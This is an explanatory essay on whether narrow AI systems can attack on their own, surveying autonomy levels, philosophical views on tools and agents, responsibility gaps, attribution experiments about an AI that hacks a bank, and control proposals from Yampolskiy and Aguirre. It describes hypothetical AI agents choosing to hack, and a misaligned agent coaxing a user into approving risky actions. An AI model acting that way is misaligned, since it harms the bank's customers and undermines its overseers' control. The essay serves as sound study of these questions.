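# Tool or agent: can an AI system short of general intelligence carry out attacks on its own?

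## The question and the comparison with a gun

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, operate a web browser and work through long technical jobs, and some of them have taken part in attacks on computer networks. People disagree about how to describe that part. One view holds that an AI system is a weapon like any other, which makes an attacker stronger but does nothing until somebody uses it. The rival view holds that some AI systems can attack with nobody using them, and that they do not need general intelligence to do so. (General intelligence means, roughly, the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ.)

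The usual comparison is with a gun. A gun multiplies force by letting a weak person kill a strong one from across a street, but a loaded pistol can lie in a drawer for fifty years without hurting anyone. Some writers reject the comparison for AI, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who contrasts AI with the atom bomb on this point. Listing everything that has to happen in a shooting helps clarify what the comparison means.

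1. Deciding to attack. The shooter settles on violence, for whatever reason.
2. Choosing the target. The shooter picks the person or thing to hit.
3. Choosing the moment. The shooter waits, and pulls the trigger when the time seems right.
4. Carrying out the steps. The shooter loads, aims and fires, and the gun turns the pull of a finger into a bullet in flight.
5. Overcoming obstacles. If the gun jams or the target ducks behind a car, the shooter clears the jam or moves.
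6. Keeping the operation running. The shooter reloads and carries on.

The gun only helps carry out the steps. The later cases, from automatic weapons and computer worms to hacking campaigns and attacks that no person ordered, all involve the same six tasks. The list is needed because "it acted on its own" is seldom simply true or false of a whole attack. A person can also do only part of a task, for instance by ordering an attack on any bank with a certain weakness and leaving a program to find out which banks have it, or can do the task months ahead. People can reasonably disagree about how much of a task someone must do, and how close to the event, before it counts as that person's act.

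### Tools, agents and autonomy

A tool is a system, such as a pocket calculator, that produces a result only when a person uses it and leaves the decision to act with that person. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described tool AIs as systems that "sit there until you ask them to do something". A tool can still be dangerous. Aguirre's own example, in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, is a chainsaw, which he compares with a pet tiger.

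An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions toward a goal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner maps a flat, works out a route and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. People have long disagreed about what else the word requires. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the term in AI research back to 1973 and quotes a 1999 textbook that found no accepted definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that little has changed since. It compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI's centers on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's centers on a language model directing its own process and use of software tools.

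Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. Bent sets three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal through planning in several steps, and some persistent record of the environment's state that guides decisions. A thermostat does not meet these requirements because it does not plan.

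Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A washing machine has a good deal of autonomy in this sense, because once somebody presses the button, it fills, heats, spins and drains unattended. Russell and Norvig also use the word in a stricter sense, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns for itself. A washing machine has almost no autonomy by that standard. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that many later authors have adopted the stricter sense.

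The weaker sense, which is the one used from here on, concerns whether an attack needs an operator, the person who launches and directs a system during its use (not the people who built it). The stricter sense matters most when an attack meets obstacles, because a machine that can only replay its designer's plan will probably stop at the first obstacle the designer did not foresee.

Generality is the range of tasks and settings a system can handle. A chatbot that can translate a letter, repair a spreadsheet formula and suggest a dinner from what is in the fridge has a lot of generality. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as filtering spam or recognising a radar signal. People disagree about where narrow AI ends and general AI begins.

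That leaves the language-model agent. A language model is the program inside a chatbot, trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with software that lets it take actions, receive the results and continue. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) write in *Agents of Chaos* that such systems "do not merely describe actions, they perform them". If somebody tells an agent to clear an inbox, for example, the model writes a command to open the first message, the software executes it and returns the contents, and the model writes the next command. The loop continues until the inbox is empty or something stops it.

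Their experiment also shows that the line between tool and agent can blur in practice. They gave several language-model agents email accounts, a chat server and a virtual computer each, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. By default, the software, an open-source package called OpenClaw, activated each agent every thirty minutes, without a message from anyone, to check whether anything needed doing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a tool that acts only when asked. But most actions still began with a person, the scheduled jobs often failed to run, and even an agent instructed to act autonomously kept asking for more detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the technical faults explain part of this, but even after the repairs they did not see the agents organise their own work unprompted.

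### How capability, generality and autonomy come apart

A machine can be capable (good at its tasks), general or autonomous without being all three, so progress in AI need not increase them together. A thermostat has hardly any capability and no generality, but it runs a boiler for years without anybody approving each step. A chess program plays better than any human but is as narrow as the thermostat, and it does nothing until someone starts a game. A self-driving car gets through city traffic with no driver, which takes both skill and a high degree of autonomy, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

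Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade such differences by scoring systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and efficacy. Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, and physical environments count for more than simulated ones.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
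| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The car scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy and lower on generality. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and some look odd. AlphaGo gets the same 3 for autonomy as Claude with tools, although people have to start and end its games. The two language models are also well behind current ones. Still, only a strange scale would reverse the order of the car and the chatbot on both counts, and that order is enough to show that a system can be autonomous without being general.

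A system's efficacy depends heavily on what people connect it to. A language model that can do little direct harm from a chat window can do much more once it can run commands on other people's computers, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user. Their worked example is a research report on the economics of AI, but the scheme fits an everyday task just as well, such as planning a weekend trip to Lisbon.

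| Level | User's role | What happens with the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller plans and books. The agent suggests search terms and summarises hotel reviews on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts an itinerary and the traveller edits it. They split the work, and the traveller can take over any part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads. It asks whether a cheap flight matters more than a late start, and the traveller can comment and request changes but not take the controls. |
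| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the flight and the hotel by itself. It stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a yes before it pays. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything, and finds another flight if the first one sells out. The traveller can read the log or hit an emergency off-switch. |

(Feng and colleagues keep "operator" for the user at level 1. In the broader sense defined earlier, the traveller who sends the agent off at level 4 is an operator too, though one with little left to do.)

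Products on the market already span this range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 of them as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly sat at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at 4 to 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4 and needed the user's approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser acted on its own once instructed. Some business agents started without a new instruction each time, when an email arrived or a database changed.

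At all five levels, though, the traveller wanted to go to Lisbon. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so their scale begins after somebody has made one. Applied to an attack, the scale measures how much of the work a person does once the attack is under way, but not who decided to attack. A person could still have ordered a level 5 attack. Their definition also allows the user to be another AI system, in which case the request need not come directly from a person.

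The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. With the same model, software tools and computer, developers can build an agent for any of the five levels by choosing when it must stop and consult its user. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must check with its user before every action, while a weak one that runs unattended on a simple job has high autonomy, as the thermostat does.

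This seems right, with two qualifications. The first is that designers can limit an agent's autonomy more easily than they can increase it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that researchers at ExxonMobil wrote for use inside the company, treats capability as an upper limit on how much freedom an agent can sensibly have. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent with an employee who is able to do a job alone but still needs a manager's signature. Policy can require the signature, but it can't make an agent capable of a task that is beyond it. They do allow that a less capable system may get more freedom within tight bounds, which fits the case of the thermostat.

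The second qualification is that users, as well as designers, set the level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default needs the user's approval for each action. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unbroken work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across the release of new models, but should have jumped with new releases if capability were the only cause. These figures come from one company and cover one product, and stretches of work are a rough proxy for autonomy, but they suggest that people were granting less autonomy than the models could handle.

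Even if a person approved every step of a hacking campaign, the software may not have needed the approvals, since the attacker may simply have preferred to watch. The design claim assumes that a system stays at the level its designers chose. Feng and colleagues themselves raise the worry that it may not, asking how to catch a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with its user's) that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

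### Three questions in one comparison

Someone who compares AI to a gun could be making a claim about whether the machine can act without an operator, whether its goal is its own, or who is to blame. There is no need to separate these claims for a gun, because the shooter acts, has the goal and usually takes the blame. The distinction matters for a self-driving car. If the car hits a cyclist while taking a passenger to an address they typed in, it acted without a driver, its goal came from the passenger, and the blame might fall on the manufacturer, the company that runs the fleet, the cyclist or nobody.

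Whether a machine can act without an operator is a factual question, and the six tasks are a way to answer it case by case.

It is harder to say whether the goal is the machine's own, because people disagree about what would settle it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected definitions that differ on this point. In one from 1997, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in another from 1999, agents act to meet "their design objectives", which are presumably the designer's. Many researchers avoid the problem. Staufer and colleagues, for example, use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, and use "autonomy" to mean automation without a person in the loop, not a will. That is a sensible way to write about software, but it leaves open whether anything more is needed for a goal to belong to the system that pursues it, and theories of agency disagree about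 this.

Blame is a question for law and ethics, and much of the writing on AI agents assumes an answer from the start. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean only the accountability of people and institutions. Zheng and colleagues hold the organisation that delegates its authority accountable, even at their highest level, where no person steps in while the agent runs. Neither position implies that a person carried out the act. A company can be answerable for what its machine did precisely because it left the machine unattended, so showing that someone is always to blame would not show that a person always carries out the attack.

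## The view that a person always pulls the trigger

People who call AI a tool can accept that it may work unattended for hours on a complicated job, and still point out that people built it, gave it a purpose, connected it to other computers and switched it on. Suppose a gardener sets a sprinkler timer in April, and in July, while the gardener is abroad, the sprinkler floods the neighbour's cellar. Hardly anyone would say that the timer attacked the cellar. The gardener flooded it through carelessness in April, despite not choosing the cellar or the night of the flood.

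The same reasoning covers a person who orders a program to attack any bank with a certain weakness. On the tool view, that person also chose the banks and the time of the attack, but did so earlier and in general terms. Giving the order therefore counts as pulling the trigger, and everything the program does afterwards counts as an effect of that order, even if it takes unusually long.

### What the machine lacks

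In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Anoush Margaryan (2025) defends this view against Harari, who had called AI an agent on television. Margaryan argues that treating AI as a competitor hands agency to machines, which in practice means to whoever designs and controls them. Margaryan also rejects calling AI a collaborator, because collaboration needs partners of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. In Margaryan's view, a person uses AI to act on something for that person's own purposes. An agent needs forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity (roughly, planning ahead, acting on purpose, adjusting one's conduct along the way and examining one's own motives), and machines currently have none of these.

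The essay is short and mostly asserts that last step. A language-model agent that drafts a plan, checks its progress and revises the plan at least appears to show forethought and self-correction, so a defender of the tool view needs to explain why this doesn't count. Margaryan also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", a recommendation that would be unnecessary for a simple tool such as a hammer.

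Deborah Johnson gives a fuller argument in *Computer systems* (2006). On the traditional account in moral philosophy, an action has to meet five conditions. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". The agent's body does something. The mental states cause the bodily event, the event has an effect in the world, and the effect falls on somebody it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers meet all the conditions except the mental states. For instance, a computer's internal states cause an output, which may switch off a patient's life support.

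Johnson illustrates the missing condition with a shooting. John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. John had an intending to act that Jack lacked, and it came from John's freedom to choose. The unpredictability of some computer programs might be called a kind of freedom, but Johnson answers that nobody can know whether it resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This seems right, but it does not establish Johnson's conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents, because it also means that nobody can know the two kinds of freedom differ in that way.

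Another part of Johnson's argument doesn't depend on freedom. A soldier buries a landmine, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Nobody was there to set it off, and neither the soldier nor the mine's designer meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded, which makes it different from a boulder that happens to roll down a hill. Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm (a program that spreads itself) in each one. It learns as it goes, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns in the way its designer set it up to learn, and designer, program and user act together. If the designer and user can't foresee the results, they are taking a risk with other people's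 computers and should answer for it.

Johnson calls computers "moral entities", though not moral agents, because designers build them to respond to certain inputs with certain results. Johnson therefore does not treat them as neutral.

In the landmine example, however, the mine had no operator when it went off, and no person chose the victim or the moment. Johnson says that computer systems, once people have deployed them, can behave independently and without human intervention. Johnson therefore accepts, in one of the best-known defences of the tool view, that a machine can carry out an attack with no one operating it. But Johnson denies that the machine does it *alone*, because the people who made and placed it remain part of the act. This claim is about whose act it was, and it would hold for any machine that people made, however capable.

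### Whether calling it an agent explains anything

In *An Agent or a Tool?* (*Contemporary Aesthetics*, 2025), David Holtgrave allows that AI may count as an agent under some definition, but asks what that description adds when a person is also involved. If a painter puts bread in a toaster, one could say that the toaster toasted the bread, and so count two agents, but "the painter toasted the bread" leaves nothing out.

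The painter then buys a robot that paints on command. The first results are far from what the painter wanted, but with practice the painter learns how to phrase commands and what to expect, until using the robot is like using a brush. A visitor who watches the robot work will still insist that the robot made the picture. Holtgrave thinks the visitor sees an agent only because the visitor lacks the painter's practical knowledge. Someone who burns their hair by drying it with a toaster would do better to learn what a toaster is for than to explain the burn by what the toaster wanted.

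Two objections are that nobody understands the inside of a modern AI system and that it can give different answers to the same request. Holtgrave replies that photographers master cameras without knowing the physics, and that a person who throws dice can intend a random result. A harder case is the labourer on a building site, who is useful to an employer much as a tool is but is certainly an agent. Holtgrave answers that when the labourer's work goes wrong, it would be odd to blame the employer's poor grasp of how to use labourers.

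Holtgrave's argument works well for art, where somebody usually wants a picture and keeps trying until they get it, but I would not extend it to every attack. Knowing how to use something doesn't show whether it is a tool or an agent. A shepherd knows exactly what a good sheepdog will do at each whistle, and the dog is still an agent. The argument also needs a person who can take over the machine's share of the agency, and it is weakest when the user asked for something harmless and the machine broke into a bank to provide it. Holtgrave would say that the user handled the tool badly. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the result was a bank robbery, which takes many well-chosen steps, rather than just a mess.

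### The older argument about guns

Philosophers argued about guns in much the same terms before anyone applied them to language models. "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", a slogan of America's National Rifle Association, rests on the idea that technology is morally neutral. The philosopher Heyndels observes that few people who hold this idea defend it explicitly. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt, who defends it in a 2014 paper that takes its title from the slogan.

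Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument and then attacks it. Pitt holds that if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining it, and we can't. The standard counterexample is the low bridges on Long Island. According to a disputed account, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to block buses, and so keep out Black people who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Pitt replies that the racism can't be found in the blueprint, which gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed but marks neither number as a value.

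Miller replies that some features make no sense without the value. High bars between the seats of city benches, for example, stop homeless people from lying down. Miller says an artefact embodies the value if a feature is necessary for such a purpose and has no other reasonable justification. Miller also objects that Pitt's definition of a value, as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs that moves them to act, comes close to ruling out values in objects.

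Applied to AI, Pitt's position would be that a language model is a very large collection of numbers, and that any good or evil that comes of it belongs to the people who train and use it. That is harder to maintain for a model than for a gun. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with break-ins, and by Miller's test a model that refuses embodies a value, since the training has little other justification. But even if Miller is right, a model can embody a value without being able to act. A sea wall, an example Miller discusses, embodies the value of safety but does nothing on its own. The dispute over neutrality therefore can't settle whether a person always pulls the trigger.

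The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought both sides of the gun debate were wrong. He made the argument in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and again in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*. The NRA treats the gun as a neutral carrier of its owner's will, while its opponents treat it as something that turns a good citizen into a criminal. Latour considers an angry man who wants to hurt somebody, isn't strong enough, and picks up a gun. If the man does only what he had planned, the gun was just a tool. More often, Latour thinks, a new goal appears that neither the man nor the gun had before, and the man who wanted to injure now wants to kill. The one who acts is then a "citizen-gun", a combination in which both parts have changed, since the gun is also different once someone is holding it. Latour concludes that everything that took part has to share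 responsibility.

A gun seems to change some people more than others. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military job, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, whom Miller quotes, carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and was sure he would eventually fire it.

Latour's idea applies to AI most naturally when somebody is deciding whether to attack. A bored teenager who would never spend two years learning to break into a bank might try it if it took only one typed sentence. In that case the AI system helped produce the decision even though a person made it, and the slogan leaves this out. But Latour's account doesn't support the view that machines attack alone either, because it holds that nothing acts alone, including people ("B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies"). And since he already counts a pistol as a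 participant in the action, his terms can't express whatever difference there is between a pistol and an AI agent.

### Who answers for the machine

Some people defend the word "tool" mainly because they think the word "agent" obscures who is responsible. Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023) urges readers to stop saying "AI did this" and to picture a big puppet whose strings are sometimes hard to see. It argues that the more independence people ascribe to the technology, the more easily its makers can shirk responsibility. It adapts the gun slogan to say that AI doesn't tell lies, people use AI to tell lies. Johnson similarly worries that talk of independent machine agents separates the machine's behaviour from the people who created and deployed it, and encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own.

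The worry is reasonable, but calling an AI system an agent can be convenient for a company and still be accurate. It also doesn't have to excuse anybody, since dog owners often have to pay for what their dogs do. People can shift blame by calling something a tool, too. The gun slogan shifts it from the manufacturer to the person who fired, and an AI company could blame its customers in the same way by saying "it's only a tool."

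Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the opposite concern, that people may blame somebody who doesn't deserve it. He starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if that person had enough control. Control normally passes from the manufacturer to the user along with the operating manual. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

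Matthias argues that machines that learn break this arrangement. He imagines a Mars rover that films the ground and records how hard each stretch is to cross, so that it can avoid similarly difficult ground later. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, and the rover chose its route using data it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

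The loss of control comes in stages. In an older program that works from written rules, a programmer can read the rules and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, so people can only test it from outside. If it also learns by trial and error on the job, mistakes are part of how it works, and it may have changed since the last test. Expert supervision often doesn't solve the problem, because the machine may be too fast to follow, or people may be using it because no expert is available. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Robert Sparrow applied this idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly answer for a war crime committed by such a weapon.

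Johnson's remark about risk is one reply. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a town can't foresee whom it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite someone. Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the lost half-hour. The distinction matters little for a program built for hacking, where the danger is large and obvious, but it matters more for a general-purpose assistant that does something its makers' careful testing didn't reveal.

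In *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci discuss writers who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem. As a practical remedy, they propose designing systems so that people keep "meaningful human control" over them. If that works, the gap need not open. But this would mean keeping machines out of some of the jobs where Matthias thought supervision impossible, and he doubted that society would give up using them.

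Whether anyone is to blame for an attack doesn't settle whether a person or the machine carried it out. Before discussing learning machines, Matthias describes an ordinary remote-controlled rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when its driver can see little and the signal takes twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame for the loss, but people still wouldn't consider the rover an agent.

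### Whom people name as the cause

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested how people divide responsibility when an AI system attacks. In five online studies, British and American participants read a short story in which hackers' work empties accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. They scored each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without it. The scores did not have to add up to 100.

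In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers its options and decides to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI higher than Brown as a cause (80 to 42), for blame (78 to 45) and for foresight (68 to 38). They also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16) than without Brown (38).

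The second study varied the AI's autonomy by changing who chose the goal and who chose the means. A little over 50 people read each version.

| AI autonomy | What happens in the story | Cause: Brown / AI | Blame: Brown / AI | Foresight: Brown / AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| Medium | Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
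| High | Brown only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI decides to seek money and power | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |

When Brown ordered the break-in, participants saw him as the main cause, although the AI got past the bank's protections and moved the money. The tool view would predict this. The result is also unusual, because earlier research with two human characters found that people tend to pick whoever was closest to the harm as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to depart from its orders.

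Once the AI chose the means, the order reversed. Whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference, which is surprising because Brown requests nothing in the high-autonomy version. He only talks about wanting to fund a campaign, yet participants still rated him nearly halfway up the scale for both cause and blame. People seem reluctant to say the human played no part, even when he does almost nothing.

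The third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did, Brown scored 84 as a cause and the AI 56. When the AI told him only to make money and the hacking was his own idea, he scored 93 and the AI 27. So a human who chose to hack scored higher than an AI that made the same choice (93 against 80), and an AI that gave the vague instruction scored lower than a human who gave it (27 against 51).

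The fourth study, which kept 159 participants, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. Brown, who again ordered the break-in, scored 86 as a cause, the developer 78 and the AI 54, and the gap between Brown and the developer was not statistically significant. In the other version, the developer had skipped proper safety tests, and Brown asked for money and went grocery shopping. The developer and the AI scored about the same in that version. Brown's scores were lower than in the second study, while the AI's were largely unchanged. The developer's presence may not fully explain this difference, because the second study's stories also included a passage about Brown's political plans.

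In the fifth study, again with 160 people, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the attack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown ordered the hacking, he scored 89 for causal responsibility, the model 52 and the tool 57. When he only asked for money, the scores were 25, 69 and 78. Brown's 25 was about half the 51 he scored in the matching version of the second study, which described a single AI.

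That last result gives some support to the worry in the Axios article, since changing how a story describes the machinery can make participants hold a person less responsible. But participants who learned what the developer had done held it responsible whether or not the AI had chosen the crime. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the responsibility gap. I think it is little or no evidence against it. Matthias asked whether blaming the manufacturer would be *fair*, and people can blame unfairly. The developers in these stories had also been reckless or negligent, whereas the gap concerns developers who did everything properly.

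The scores are some evidence of how people use words like "cause" and "blame". They suggest that people don't always see AI as just a tool, like a hammer, and that who came up with the crime matters a great deal. This could affect court rulings, because courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm.

Participants' judgments can't show whether an AI system is an agent. In the story where Brown only asks for money, participants were told that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they had no reason to question its independence. Calling something a cause also doesn't make it an agent, since a worn brake can cause a crash. Blame may be better evidence, but participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 when it followed Brown's orders, and it is hard to tell whether they thought it should have refused or were only marking its part in the damage.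 A participant who puts most of the blame on the AI and a philosopher who calls it Brown's tool could agree about everything that happened at the bank, including that Brown only asked for money and the software chose hacking, and disagree only about whose act it was.

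## The view that narrow AI is a tool and general AI an agent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has worked on AI safety for some fifteen years and thinks nobody will be able to control a machine much smarter than people. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2024 interview, he says that "guns don't kill, people with guns do", and that the same is true of tools in general. He says agents are different because they make their own decisions, and gives the example of a pit bull, which can decide to harm you.

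On this account, the tool view is right about some AI systems and wrong about others, depending mostly on how general they are. In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that the danger from AI tools comes from malevolent people, who might use them to design a virus or hack into a nuclear power plant. With agents, "AI is the adversary", and much of what works against human enemies no longer works. A government can make a treaty with another government or threaten to punish it, but Yampolskiy doubts that either would work on a superintelligence (a system better than every human at everything). He also expects a superintelligent agent to be about as deadly by accident as on purpose, whereas a person who means harm with a tool can usually do more damage than an accident would.

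Nuclear weapons are tools in this scheme, however powerful they are, because a person has to decide to use them. Yampolskiy repeated the point on Triggernometry (2026), where he also counted smarter drones as tools, so long as their AI stays below human level. An agent needs no malevolent human, because it "decides what to do and why to do it". He drew the same contrast on The Great Simplification in September 2026, where his example of a good tool was a system that only folds proteins and that a human uses to cure diseases.

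### Where the aim would come from

Yampolskiy doesn't explain in one place why a narrow system needs a person to turn it into a threat. Put together, and with some gaps filled in, his remarks suggest an argument like this:

1. An attack needs an aim. If nothing and nobody was trying to harm the target, it was an accident.
2. A system can aim only at what its model of the world includes. Yampolskiy says that squirrels have no idea how people could wipe them out, because guns and traps are outside their model of the world.
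3. A narrow system has no model of the world outside its task. A chess program represents pieces, squares and legal moves, and nothing in it stands for the opponent's bank account.
4. So a narrow system can't form the aim of attacking anyone.
5. If a narrow system takes part in an attack, a person must have supplied the aim.
6. A general system has learned about banks, passwords and people along with nearly everything else, so it could form the aim itself.

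The claim about narrow systems rests on how developers train them. Yampolskiy says that a system trained only on chess is very unlikely to be able to do synthetic biology, which is hard to dispute. But he admits that the distinction is less clear for large neural networks. A sufficiently advanced narrow system may gradually develop more general abilities, or somebody may quickly repurpose it.

The claim about general systems is only that ignorance wouldn't stop them from forming the aim of attacking. It doesn't imply that they will form it. Yampolskiy seemed to accept this in 2024. When his host, Lex Fridman, said that systems like GPT-4 were narrow AI, tools with growing capabilities but no sense of agency, Yampolskiy replied that they were "well beyond narrow AI", but on agency he said only "Not yet." So he thought at the time that a system could be general without being an agent. By September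 2026 he was saying that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had done what they decided to do.

His pit bull example raises the opposite problem. A pit bull can't play chess, predict how proteins fold or write a letter, so its range of tasks is far narrower than GPT-4's, yet he uses it as an example of an agent. He could fairly answer that a dog is general in the way that matters, since it copes with streets, strangers and other dogs. But that answer suggests that the dog is an agent because it has aims and acts on them, and a system could have a great deal of general knowledge without having aims or acting on them.

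### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, shares Yampolskiy's main recommendation, which is to build useful tools but not superintelligence. But he sorts AI systems differently, by autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he reads the letters A-G-I. He thinks the danger is most acute when a system is strong in all three. Writing in March 2025, he thought only humans had that combination. He defines in an appendix when each property counts as strong.

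| Property | Strong if the system | Examples | Systems that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or would do so after easy changes | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing program MuZero | The protein-folding program AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
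| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Aguirre would regulate a system more strictly the more of the three properties it is strong in. Developers could freely train a system that is strong in one, though they might need a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the risk is low enough) to release it. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training and pass independent audits before release. A system strong in all three would need approval before training began and an off-switch that nobody could remove. He would ban systems above certain limits on computing power until countries agreed to raise the limits. He also suggests an exception for especially risky uses. He thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and only answers questions,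 so in his view a system can be very dangerous without acting on its own.

He calls what remains Tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use, rather than a rival or replacement. The least worrying kinds have at most one of the three properties. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and AlphaGo (very capable, but narrow and easy to control). Systems with two of the properties can also be tools, but they take more work to manage.

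Aguirre thinks that control means people should make the important decisions themselves, and that anything a system does on its own should come with a guarantee that limits it. By a guarantee he means an estimate of how likely a failure is and a reason to believe it, which engineers already have to provide in other safety-critical fields. Some guarantees might one day be mathematical proofs, for example that a human can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things for short programs, but not for anything like a modern AI model.

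Aguirre counts the auction bot as a tool because its owner can predict the range of things it will do and can stop it. It isn't a tool in the ordinary sense, because the bot, rather than a person, decides when to bid and how much. It also fits badly with his own remark that tool AIs sit there until somebody asks them to do something, since a system can be under control and still act without being asked.

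### Whether a narrow system can act alone

In Yampolskiy's account, a human decides to use a narrow system. Aguirre treats generality and autonomy as separate properties, so he accepts that a narrow system can act by itself, as a self-driving car does. He would leave self-driving cars under existing regulation and reserve heavier liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

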